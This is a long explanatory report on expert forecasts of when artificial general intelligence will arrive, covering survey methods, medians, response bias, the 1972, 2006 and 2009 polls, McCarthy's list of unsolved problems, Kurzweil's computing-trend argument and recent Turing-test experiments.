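# Expert views on when artificial general intelligence will arrive and what it requires, from the 2000s to 2026

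## What experts are asked, and how to read their answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the field began in 1955 with the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and that researchers soon promised human-level machines within a few decades. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years away such machines were. Such polls became common only in the 2000s. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research group AI Impacts last updated in January 2024, includes 20 of them, and all but Michie's date from 2005 or later.

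People who work on AI know the technology and how fast it has moved, so their guesses are worth having, but they are still guesses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the largest of these surveys up to 2023, warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. How much weight a predicted date deserves depends a good deal on who was asked and on the exact question.

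### Definition, probability, year

A complete forecast defines a milestone and gives a probability and a year, as in "There is a 50% chance that by 2045 a machine can do any office job as well as the average office worker." If any of these is missing, nobody can judge later how good the forecast was.

The investor Nathan Benaich made an incomplete forecast in October 2026. His annual *State of AI Report* ends with nine predictions for the coming twelve months, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions every year, so Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how he will grade this one, since it comes with no definition. It also has no probability, so a reader can't tell whether Benaich is nearly certain or just thinks AGI by then is a bit more likely than not.

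Some older polls asked for dates without probabilities, which makes the answers hard to interpret. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, attendees picked the span of years in which machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts suggests that such answers may amount to 50% estimates, but it's unclear how the participants understood the question.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so someone who expected a world war to stop all research in the 2030s was supposed to ignore that when answering.

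The definition causes most of the trouble, and people have gone about it in three quite different ways.

One is the Turing test, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. A survey of attendees at the 2009 AGI conference used this test as one of its milestones. Passing in a casual five-minute chat is much easier than passing in a long interrogation by a suspicious specialist, and AI Impacts doubts that the participants all had the same version in mind.

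Other researchers define the milestone by human jobs. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as "a typical human". They chose a new term for this, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because phrases like "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular camps. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most". If machines could do the 600 rarest of 1,000 professions, they could do most professions, even if most working people were in the other 400.

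Definitions of this kind also differ in how strict they are. In the AI Impacts surveys, the machine must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, excludes physical work but compares the machine with professionals near the top of their occupation.

AGI can also be defined by mental abilities instead of jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a definition of this kind that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. It lists ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and a machine reaches AGI when it matches a well-educated adult in all of them. A program that drafts excellent contracts but can't remember yesterday's client might replace a fair number of lawyers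 while scoring badly on memory.

Reused labels add to the confusion. AI Impacts counts at least three surveys that use the term HLMI with different definitions. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues, who drafted their report with language models and then checked it, attribute Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which used a much stricter one.

Experts may also differ on when a milestone counts as reached. A capable system might first exist inside one company, then spread into ordinary use, and only after that show up in statistics on jobs or output. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The AI Impacts surveys try to avoid this ambiguity by telling respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anybody adopts it.

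### What a median of 2040 means

Suppose a survey contains the question "By what year do you see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that this machine exists?" An invented respondent, call her Anna, answers 2030, 2040 and 2075. Her three dates divide the future into four stretches:

- up to 2030: 10%
- from 2030 to 2040: another 40%
- from 2040 to 2075: another 40%
- after 2075, or never: the remaining 10%

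The middle date, 2040, is Anna's median year, meaning she thinks the machine is equally likely to arrive before or after it. She is not predicting that it will arrive in 2040. If she spreads her chances evenly within each stretch, each year of the 2030s gets 4% and each year between 2040 and 2075 gets a little over 1%, so 2040 gets at most 4%. Arrival in 2060 would not make her wrong in any simple sense, because she put a 40% chance on the years from 2040 to 2075. Arrival in 2028 would count against her somewhat, since she gave only a 10% chance to arrival by 2030, but it wouldn't refute her either. A single forecast of this kind is hard to mark right or wrong. With a hundred forecasts from Anna on different subjects, one could check whether about half of the events had happened by her median years.

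Her dates are points on a curve. Write $F(t)$ for the probability she gives to the machine existing by year $t$. Then

$$F(2030)=0.1,\quad F(2040)=0.5,\quad F(2075)=0.9.$$

Researchers can give respondents a probability and ask for the year, as above (a fixed-probability question), or give them a year and ask for the probability, as in "How likely is it by 2040?" (a fixed-year question). Real respondents' answers depend on which form they get, whereas a perfectly consistent Anna would answer 50% to the 2040 question. Grace and colleagues therefore gave each form to a random half of their respondents and combined the results. This report returns later to the size of the gap between the two halves.

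Some questions come in two steps. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how likely it was that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asked in what year this would happen if it did (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). A hypothetical panellist who answers 60% to the first question and gives a median of 2050 for the second puts only a 30% chance on AGI by 2050 (half of 60%). Quoting only "2050" would make this person sound much more confident than they are.

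For a group, "median" has a second meaning. Müller and Bostrom took the middle value of all the respondents' 50% years, so half the respondents gave an earlier year and half a later one. The median is a better summary here than the average because respondents can name years far in the future but not in the past, so a few very late answers tend to pull the average late. If three people answer 2035, 2040 and 3000, the median is 2040, while the average is 2358, which is far from all three answers. Müller and Bostrom also let respondents answer "never" but left those answers out of their calculations, so their figures cover only the people who named a year.

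AI Impacts researchers instead fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then average the curves year by year. Their headline figure is the date when the average curve crosses 50%. This may not be close to any date a respondent gave.

### Unsure, or divided?

Averaging also hides how much experts disagree. Suppose ten experts all say there's a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. In a second group of ten, five say 95% and five say 5%. The average is 50% in both groups. The experts in the first group agree that they don't know whether AGI will arrive by then. Those in the second group are all nearly sure, but half of them expect the wrong outcome.

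Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. One of the narrower questions was how likely machines were to be able to do the whole job of a retail salesperson within twenty years. The middle half of the answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Adamczewski recommends against reporting a survey as a single median year. To show how uncertain the typical expert is, he would give two points on the combined curve, such as the years when the probability reaches 20% and 80%. He would also give the range that covers the middle half of the experts, to show how much they disagree.

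The respondents seem to have been only partly aware of this disagreement. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

The shaded band around the average curve in published graphs is usually a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the researchers have measured the average, not how widely expert opinion is spread. The band for 2023 is narrower than the one for 2022 because nearly four times as many people took part. Grace and colleagues say that the experts' views had not converged.

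### Who replies

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Müller and Bostrom heard back from 65% of the people they invited from two AGI meetings they had helped host in Oxford, and from 10% of the members of the Greek AI association, most of whom had probably never heard of them. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors, and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes this rate as ordinary for a survey of this size, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, with around 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

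A low response rate distorts the result only when the people who don't reply hold different views from those who do. AI Impacts looked up non-respondents to check, and found two groups that replied less often and also thought somewhat differently. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad, though they made up only around a tenth of the researchers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than the others, so the survey has slightly too few early dates. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to limit how much the survey attracted people with strong opinions about the dangers of AI.

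Who is surveyed matters at least as much. People who think AGI is near are more likely to go to a conference about building it, and most people underestimate how long their own projects will take. For both reasons, AI Impacts expects AGI researchers' answers to be biased toward early dates, though it acknowledges that nobody else has such relevant expertise.

### Where the opinions come from

Expert opinion on AGI reaches the public through four main channels, each with its own weak spot.

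In a one-off survey, researchers put the same questions to many specialists once. The four AI Impacts surveys count as one-off because each round goes to people who published at recent conferences, and most of the respondents change. The main weakness is that respondents spend perhaps 15 minutes on a subject outside their daily work.

A repeated panel surveys the same people more than once, so when the average forecast changes, one can check whether individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). LEAP's main weakness is that it is new, so almost none of its long-range forecasts can be checked yet.

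Statements by named people come from interviews, essays and talks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that the heads of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else. But they were optimists to begin with, need to raise money, and rarely define what they are predicting.

Roadmaps set out the abilities or research steps that their authors think lead to general machine intelligence. They cover what the machine would need, which the other three mostly skip. But a roadmap can only be as good as its authors' theory of intelligence, and there is no agreed theory to check it against.

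Only surveys and panels have respondents to count, and their totals need some care. Müller and Bostrom counted people twice if they belonged to two of the surveyed groups. AI Impacts showed most questions to a random part of its sample, so 1,714 of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023 answered about HLMI. The 2016 count comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 2024 count from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the count for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

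| Year | Who was asked | How many answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Attendees of the AI@50 conference | 123, on simulating human intelligence |
| 2009 | Attendees of the AGI conference | 21 |
| 2012–13 | Attendees of three meetings, Greek AI researchers, most-cited AI authors | 170 of 549 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 |
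| 2023 | Authors at six AI publication venues | 2,778 of about 20,000 |
| 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |
| 2025 | AI researchers, in the AAAI survey | 475 |
| 2025–26 | LEAP's experts and superforecasters | 264 in both the first and the eighth round |

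## What leading researchers said in the 2000s

In July 2006 Dartmouth College celebrated fifty years since the summer project that launched AI as a field of research. At the anniversary conference, AI@50, the organisers put 39 multiple-choice questions to the audience over three days and collected the answers with wireless voting devices. One of them asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The organisers never published the results, but they gave them to Müller and Bostrom, who printed these counts:

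| Time until such machines | Share of votes | Number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or less | 5% | 6 |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 3 |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 14 |
| Over 50 years | 41% | 50 |
| Never | 41% | 50 |

Only 23 of the 123 voters expected such machines by 2056, a pessimistic result for an AI anniversary. The audience included many prominent researchers, among them the five living participants of the 1956 project, as well as several dozen graduate students and postdocs whose places the US defence research agency DARPA had paid for. The counts don't separate the students' and postdocs' votes from the professors', so it's hard to know how much the result reflects expert opinion.

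The wording may have pushed people toward "never". The researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some voters took "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. This fits the audience's answers to two other questions, about when people would understand the brain's basic mental steps and its architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. About half expected this within 50 years (49% for the mental steps and 46% for the architecture), and only 21% and 14% said "never". Understanding could come some time before a working machine, and fewer people voted on these questions. Still, it's odd for 41% to rule out the machine forever when so few ruled out the knowledge needed to build it, unless they thought "every other aspect" covered more than thought.

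The answer options were also crude. Someone who expected the machines in 2060 had to give the same answer as someone who expected them in 2900. Because 81% of the votes went to the last two options, the median answer can only be placed some time after 2056. "Never" also covered both voters who thought the machines were impossible in principle and those who thought they would probably never arrive. The survey at the 2009 AGI conference avoided most of these problems by asking respondents to give years for stated probabilities.

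The speakers at Dartmouth also disagreed with each other. Of the five veterans, John McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Oliver Selfridge expected machines to plan better and have something like feelings by then, but not to reach human level. Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination, while Ray Solomonoff thought that really smart machines weren't far off. According to *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), the conference's overall verdict was that developers "still have far to go".

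### The 1972 poll was more hopeful

Researchers' views in the 2000s can be compared with a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated the number of years until a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie (1973) presented the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, in a small graph with almost no explanation, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it's unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

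Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, took the shares from a clearer table that other researchers published in 1973. In it, 27% of respondents expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. (Müller and Bostrom give somewhat different figures as percentages, but theirs add up to 62, so they are probably head counts.)

Almost 60% of the 1972 group expected human-level machines within 50 years, compared with 19% at Dartmouth. Some of this gap must come from differences in the questions. "Exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" sounds easier than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, and the 1972 results have no "never" category. But even among Dartmouth respondents who didn't vote "never", only 32% expected the machines within 50 years. Experts had probably become more pessimistic, though the two groups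 are too different to tell by how much.

The field's history would explain such a change. Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was, and for decades after that few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon.

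Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the scientists Michie polled in 1972 don't seem especially optimistic, since their median estimate was about 50 years. Michie thought there was no objective basis for predicting the speed of progress, so all anyone could do was collect subjective opinions.

AI Impacts lists two more informal polls from the 2000s. In 2005 Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to reports on "converging technologies", few of whom worked on AI, about when people would have the knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to the human brain. Their median answer was 2085. In 2007 Bruce Klein, who worked for an AGI company and was enthusiastic about the subject, asked 888 people when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. The median answer fell between 2030 and 2050.

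### The people who listed unsolved problems

McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 project, wrote in *From here to human-level AI* (2007) that people would achieve human-level AI. He thought it almost certainly required new ideas, so nobody could reliably predict the year: "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". He was inclined to bet on the 21st century. Muehlhauser found that McCarthy had given the same range 30 years earlier, in a 1977 article where he asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

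He thought the main thing missing was common sense, and his favourite illustration was an exam question. A physics student has to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but the student could also drop the barometer off the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A person can grade all of these answers, but a program can do so only if it knows about shadows and janitors, and no programmer can list in advance everything that might matter.

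McCarthy (2007) says in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that almost all AI programs so far had not needed to work out which facts were relevant, because a person had decided this beforehand. His example is MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. Within its limits it did better than practising doctors, yet it had no concept of a patient, of death, or of one event happening after another. Michie had made much the same point in 1973. Apollo's onboard computer could steer to the Moon and back, but he thought it much harder to build a machine that could go to the tobacconist's and back, since somebody might have blocked the stairs or locked the front door.

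McCarthy's list of what a human-level system needs includes:

- Reasoning that it can revise, which logicians call nonmonotonic. Told that Tweety is a bird, the system should conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw this on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.
- A grasp of context. In American legal history "Holmes" is a judge, and in literary history the name refers to his father, a poet. The system has to handle both and be able to step outside a context to reason about it.
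- Elaboration tolerance, meaning that it can take in a new fact without a person redesigning it.
- Introspection, at least enough to judge whether it is spending its thinking time well.

He also thought programs were especially bad at using hints about where to look for a solution. In 1959 he had proposed a program that would accept such advice as plain statements. Almost 40 years later he admitted that neither he nor anybody else had managed to start on it.

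McCarthy (2004) held that such requirements apply to any design, including neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units). His own method was to write knowledge down in mathematical logic, which may well have shaped the list. Handling exceptions is a well-known difficulty for logic, but it is less clear that it is difficult for a system that learns from examples. Grading the barometer answers, however, would be hard with any method.

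Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, was more interested in how to recognise human-level AI than in when it would come. In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines would have to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Sample jobs in his lecture slides include meeting planner, receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes this test as more demanding than asking a robot to earn a university degree.

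Nilsson's test has the advantage of measuring partial progress, as the fraction of jobs that machines can do, whereas a machine either passes or fails the Turing test. He wanted researchers to build a general system that people could teach to do these jobs, as they teach a new employee, rather than automate the jobs one by one with special-purpose programs.

Minsky had reason to be careful with dates. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Muehlhauser, who found many errors in the article, reports that Minsky strongly denied the quote and later said he had agreed with McCarthy's "four to four hundred years". At Dartmouth in 2006, Minsky talked about how people do research rather than about dates. He thought progress depended on a few bright people pursuing their own ideas, and that too many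 researchers did whatever was popular and published only their successes.

In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked why computer models of living things worked so much worse than models of, say, fluids. He suggested that the modellers might have a few numbers wrong, their models might be too simple, their computers might be too slow, or they might be missing something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. Faster computers would directly fix only the third problem. Brooks (2018) later wrote that the goal of human-level intelligence had attracted most researchers to AI for its first sixty years, and that their failure to get close showed how hard it was.

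### Kurzweil's date and the bet with Kapor

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human level and pass the Turing test by 2029. He estimated that a computer needs about $10^{16}$ calculations per second to do what a human brain does. Extrapolating from the long fall in the price of computing, he expected supercomputers to reach this speed around 2010 and personal computers around 2020. Brain scanning was also improving quickly, so he thought scientists would have good software models of the brain by the mid-2020s. He told the Dartmouth audience that they could be confident of human-level machines within a quarter of a century, but many of them disagreed.

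In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

The bet's terms make it one of the best-defined forecasts of the decade. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people. Kapor argued that people draw on their bodies and emotions in almost everything they say, and that judges would be able to identify a machine that lacked them. Neither man stated a probability, but they bet at even odds, so each presumably thought he had a better than 50% chance of winning.

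### What a computing trend can show

Forecasters who extrapolated computing power could calculate a year, while those who listed unsolved scientific problems mostly refused to give one. This pattern predated the 2000s. In a large collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

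The calculation is simple. If computers need to become $G$ times more powerful and their power doubles every $d$ years, then

$$\text{waiting time} = d \times \log_2 G.$$

If computing power keeps growing exponentially, a forecast of when hardware will be fast enough can still be roughly right even if its estimate for the brain is badly wrong, because the date depends on the logarithm of that estimate. If Kurzweil's estimate is too low by a factor of 1,000, making up the difference takes ten more doublings, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. That adds ten years if computing power doubles every year, or twenty if it doubles every two years.

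But the formula predicts only when computers will be fast enough, and somebody still has to know how to program them. McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. If he was right, the hardware crossed the threshold decades before Kurzweil wrote his book, and artificial general intelligence still did not arrive. McCarthy also denied that AI had its own version of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He said that a thousandfold increase in speed, more facts of the usual kind in a database, or bigger neural networks would not be enough.

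Kurzweil planned to get the software by copying the brain. Kassan objected in the magazine Skeptic that biologists had mapped the whole nervous system of a tiny worm, with about 300 neurons, but nobody had made a working computer model of it. The human cortex has about 100 million times as many neurons. This is a strong objection to copying the brain on schedule, but it doesn't apply to other ways of building intelligence.

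McCarthy may also have been too quick to dismiss computing power. He complained that chess programs reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and he saw this as proof that the programmers didn't understand how people play chess. He may have been right, but the programs still won, so at least for chess, faster machines made up for ideas that nobody had. A hardware trend is therefore some evidence about AI, because faster machines let people solve more problems without understanding them very well. But the trend doesn't show whether the whole range of human abilities can be reproduced this way.

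Past forecasts also give little reason to trust predicted dates. According to *How We're Predicting AI*, an analysis of past predictions, experts' dates differ greatly from one another, look no different from non-experts' dates, and tend to fall 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is within that range, 24 years after his book came out.

### Do missing ideas mean a long wait?

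McCarthy thought human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, but he didn't say it was centuries away. If nobody knows what the missing idea is, nobody can rule out that a student will have it next year. He refused to give a date, but he was inclined to bet on the 21st century, and at Dartmouth he called human-level AI likely by 2056, which presumably means a chance of more than 50%. Most of the audience voted for "never" or for a later date.

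A toy model shows that his position was coherent. Suppose there is a fixed 1% chance each year that somebody finds the missing idea and builds the machine. The probability that this has happened within $t$ years is

$$F(t) = 1 - 0.99^{\,t}.$$

A constant chance of success of about 1% a year gives about 5% after five years and over 99% after 500, so "maybe five years, maybe five hundred" reasonably describes the whole curve. The chance of success between 2007 and 2100 is about 61%. Because the yearly chance never changes, 30 years of failure don't shorten the expected wait, which would explain why McCarthy gave the same range in 2007 as in 1977. His remark about 2056 requires a slightly higher rate, about 1.4% a year.

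This model is simplified. There may be several missing ideas, which would make an early arrival less likely, and the yearly chance should rise as more people work on the problem with better tools. The model also gives no basis for the 1%. At 5% a year the median wait is 14 years instead of 69, and nobody can tell from a list of unsolved problems, however good, which rate is closer to the truth.

One of McCarthy's own examples shows how quickly an open problem can be solved. In 2007 he called computers' poor play at the board game Go a "scandalous weakness". He thought programs lacked a mental mechanism, the ability to divide a position into smaller ones, analyse each and work out how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, although nobody had programmed that mechanism into it. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that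 had learned to judge positions from a huge number of games, and its success depended on new ideas as well as far more computing power than anyone had used for Go in 2007.

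## The 2009 survey at the AGI conference

In March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC for people working directly on artificial general intelligence. The group was much smaller than the one polled at Dartmouth, but it answered more careful questions. The Dartmouth voters could only choose between a few broad spans of years. The three researchers published the highlights in a magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), and the full results in a journal paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (2011).

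Baum and colleagues borrowed their method from climate research. The method, expert elicitation, is a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists about something nobody can yet measure. They mainly adapted a 2006 study by Morgan, Adams and Keith on aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on how much heat the Earth gains or loses. But climate specialists have known physics and many measurements to draw on, and nobody had a tested theory of how to build AGI.

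For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success, plus a "best estimate". AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* treats the best estimate as the 50% point, which fits nearly everyone's answers, though one participant seems to have meant something else. A best estimate could also mean the single most likely year, which often comes before the median. For example, Anna, the invented respondent from the first section, had a median year of 2040, but her most likely years were all in the 2030s.

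### Four milestones and their dates

Müller and Bostrom give the 50% years for the first three milestones below, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) has the fourth.

| Milestone | What the machine has to do | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade | Solve problems as well as a schoolchild of about nine | 2030 |
| Turing test | Hold a conversation well enough to pass as human | 2040 |
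| Nobel | Do scientific work of Nobel Prize quality | 2045 |
| Superhuman | Go beyond the human level | 2045 |

The median respondent gave machines a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020 and a 90% chance by 2075. Even the most pessimistic respondents gave machines at least a 10% chance of reaching some of the milestones within a few decades.

Best estimates varied a lot. Two blog posts about the survey were also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). In one, a respondent noted from the magazine's chart that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years. In the other, a different blogger counted 15 of the 21 respondents as expecting this by the 2040s. For superhuman intelligence, the second blogger counted eleven who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". These are one reader's counts from a chart, but if they are about right, respondents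 were split almost evenly between the 2040s or earlier and never, even though the median was 2045.

### Is a Nobel Prize easier than small talk?

The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three, which surprised Goertzel and colleagues. The order is obvious in people, since far more of them learn to hold a conversation than win a Nobel Prize.

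Some respondents thought a machine might do Nobel-level work before it could pass the Turing test. One argued that a machine able to pass the test needs the same kinds of intelligence as a Nobel-level machine, but "additionally needs to fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". The blogging respondent had similarly argued that human minds get bored, wander off the task and care about sexual attraction, none of which helps with science, and he saw no good reason to spend money on imitating them. Another expert thought the third-grade milestone might come first because better language software could pass the exam without being as intelligent as a child.

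The medians in the table hide this disagreement, and they can even suggest an order that most respondents reject. Suppose three people give these years:

| Respondent | Turing test | Nobel |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2030 | 2045 |
| Second | 2040 | 2030 |
| Third | 2060 | 2050 |

The medians are 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science, as in the real survey, but two of the three people expect Nobel-quality science first.

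Some participants asked which version of the Turing test to assume. The researchers told them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, because simple chatbots might use tricks to pass the shorter test. AI Impacts infers that the researchers had a normal social conversation in mind. The blogging respondent had always assumed much tougher judges, who knew enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a machine fairly quickly. He and a colleague who pictured a friendly chat could therefore give very different years even if they agreed about the technology.

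### A hundred billion dollars a year

The authors also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a misprint, some questionnaires had $1 billion instead. According to AI Impacts, the estimated dates changed by only a few years.

Many respondents thought AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, which money can't reliably buy. This is close to McCarthy's view that the field needed new ideas. Others said that each generation of software tools has to be built with the previous one, so even a crash programme would take time. Several thought that so much money would slow research by turning scholars into administrators, and one expected it to make the field more corrupt and less tolerant of dissent. Several pointed to the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort built around a single approach. They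 favoured modest grants for many groups with different ideas.

The respondent with the blog thought money mattered, but he guessed that a well-designed programme could almost certainly reach human-level AGI in ten years for $2 billion to $4 billion in total. For anyone who agreed, $1 billion a year would have been ample, and the other $99 billion would have added little. The misprint may therefore have distorted the answers of people who thought like him less than a hundredfold error would suggest.

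Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were very likely sincere, because AGI researchers would benefit most from extra funding. This is partly right, but many respondents feared that the money would go to the wrong people, and researchers in a small field outside the mainstream had reason to expect that they would miss out on much of it. Several respondents recommended small grants, which would have suited these researchers well.

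The small change may also have a more mundane explanation. Someone who has just given dates from 2020 to 2075 is making rough estimates, and may adjust them only slightly when the next question changes the budget.

The companies whose language models now pass versions of the Turing test spent heavily on computing power, so money seems to have helped them reach this milestone. This doesn't prove that $100 billion would have done much in 2009, when few people would have known to spend it on computing power.

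### What the respondents thought AGI would need

The questionnaire listed seven specific technical approaches:

- neural networks
- probability theory
- uncertain logic, which lets a program reason from statements it only partly trusts
- evolutionary learning, which improves programs by varying them and keeping the best
- a large knowledge base written by hand
- mathematical theory
- nonlinear dynamical systems, meaning equations for complicated change over time

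A strong majority favoured the eighth option, an integrative design that combined several of the others. Probability theory had the most support among the specific approaches, but none of them had strong support from more than a few people.

The preference for combining approaches is weak evidence about what AGI requires. People who don't know which approach works would naturally give that answer, and it doesn't specify what to combine or how. Ben Goertzel was also building an integrative system, and the survey was not anonymous, so respondents may have been slightly more willing to agree with him, though he may equally have attracted colleagues who already did.

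The authors also asked whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one in a simulated world, or only a minimal one, such as a text or voice connection. A few respondents were very confident that robotics was the right path and would lead to AGI fairly soon. The rest thought robotics was probably unnecessary. Their view seems to contrast with Kapor's, though they were answering a broader question. He had argued in his bet with Kurzweil that a machine without a body couldn't pass as human in conversation.

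### What 21 people can show

Eleven of the 21 respondents were in academia, including six PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were an administrator at a non-profit and a software patent attorney. All but four respondents said they were actively doing AI research. Nobody knows how many people declined to take part.

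With only 21 answers, the median is imprecise. If the respondents had been a random sample of AGI researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run roughly from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixteenth. For the Turing test, by the two bloggers' readings of the chart, the sixth answer was about 2030 or earlier and the sixteenth was after 2049, so the small sample alone creates about twenty years of uncertainty.

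AGI researchers' likely bias toward early dates matters more than the sample size, because a larger sample from the same conference would have had the same problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that AGI researchers typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents in Müller and Bostrom's later survey, too.

The sample is still useful because its bias is known to be towards optimism. Even this group's median estimate for passing the Turing test was 31 years away, and the wider field in 2009 probably expected a longer wait, as the Dartmouth vote also suggests. The respondents shared a goal and often attended the same conference, but they disagreed about whether science or conversation was harder for a machine, so it would be a mistake to treat their dates as the product of a common theory.

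Goertzel and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that expecting human-level AGI in the coming decades was no longer a fringe view. Their survey supports this only for AGI researchers. They also cited the Dartmouth vote as broadly in agreement, which overstates the agreement, given how pessimistic those voters were.

### Machines now pass the test

The respondents' main milestone can now be tested. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) describes experiments by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges and human partners were 126 students in the first experiment and 158 people from an online platform in the second. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute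 conversations.

Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knows internet slang. If judges can't tell the machine from the person, they should pick the machine about 50% of the time.

| System | Picked as human, 5 minutes | Picked as human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
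| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not reported |
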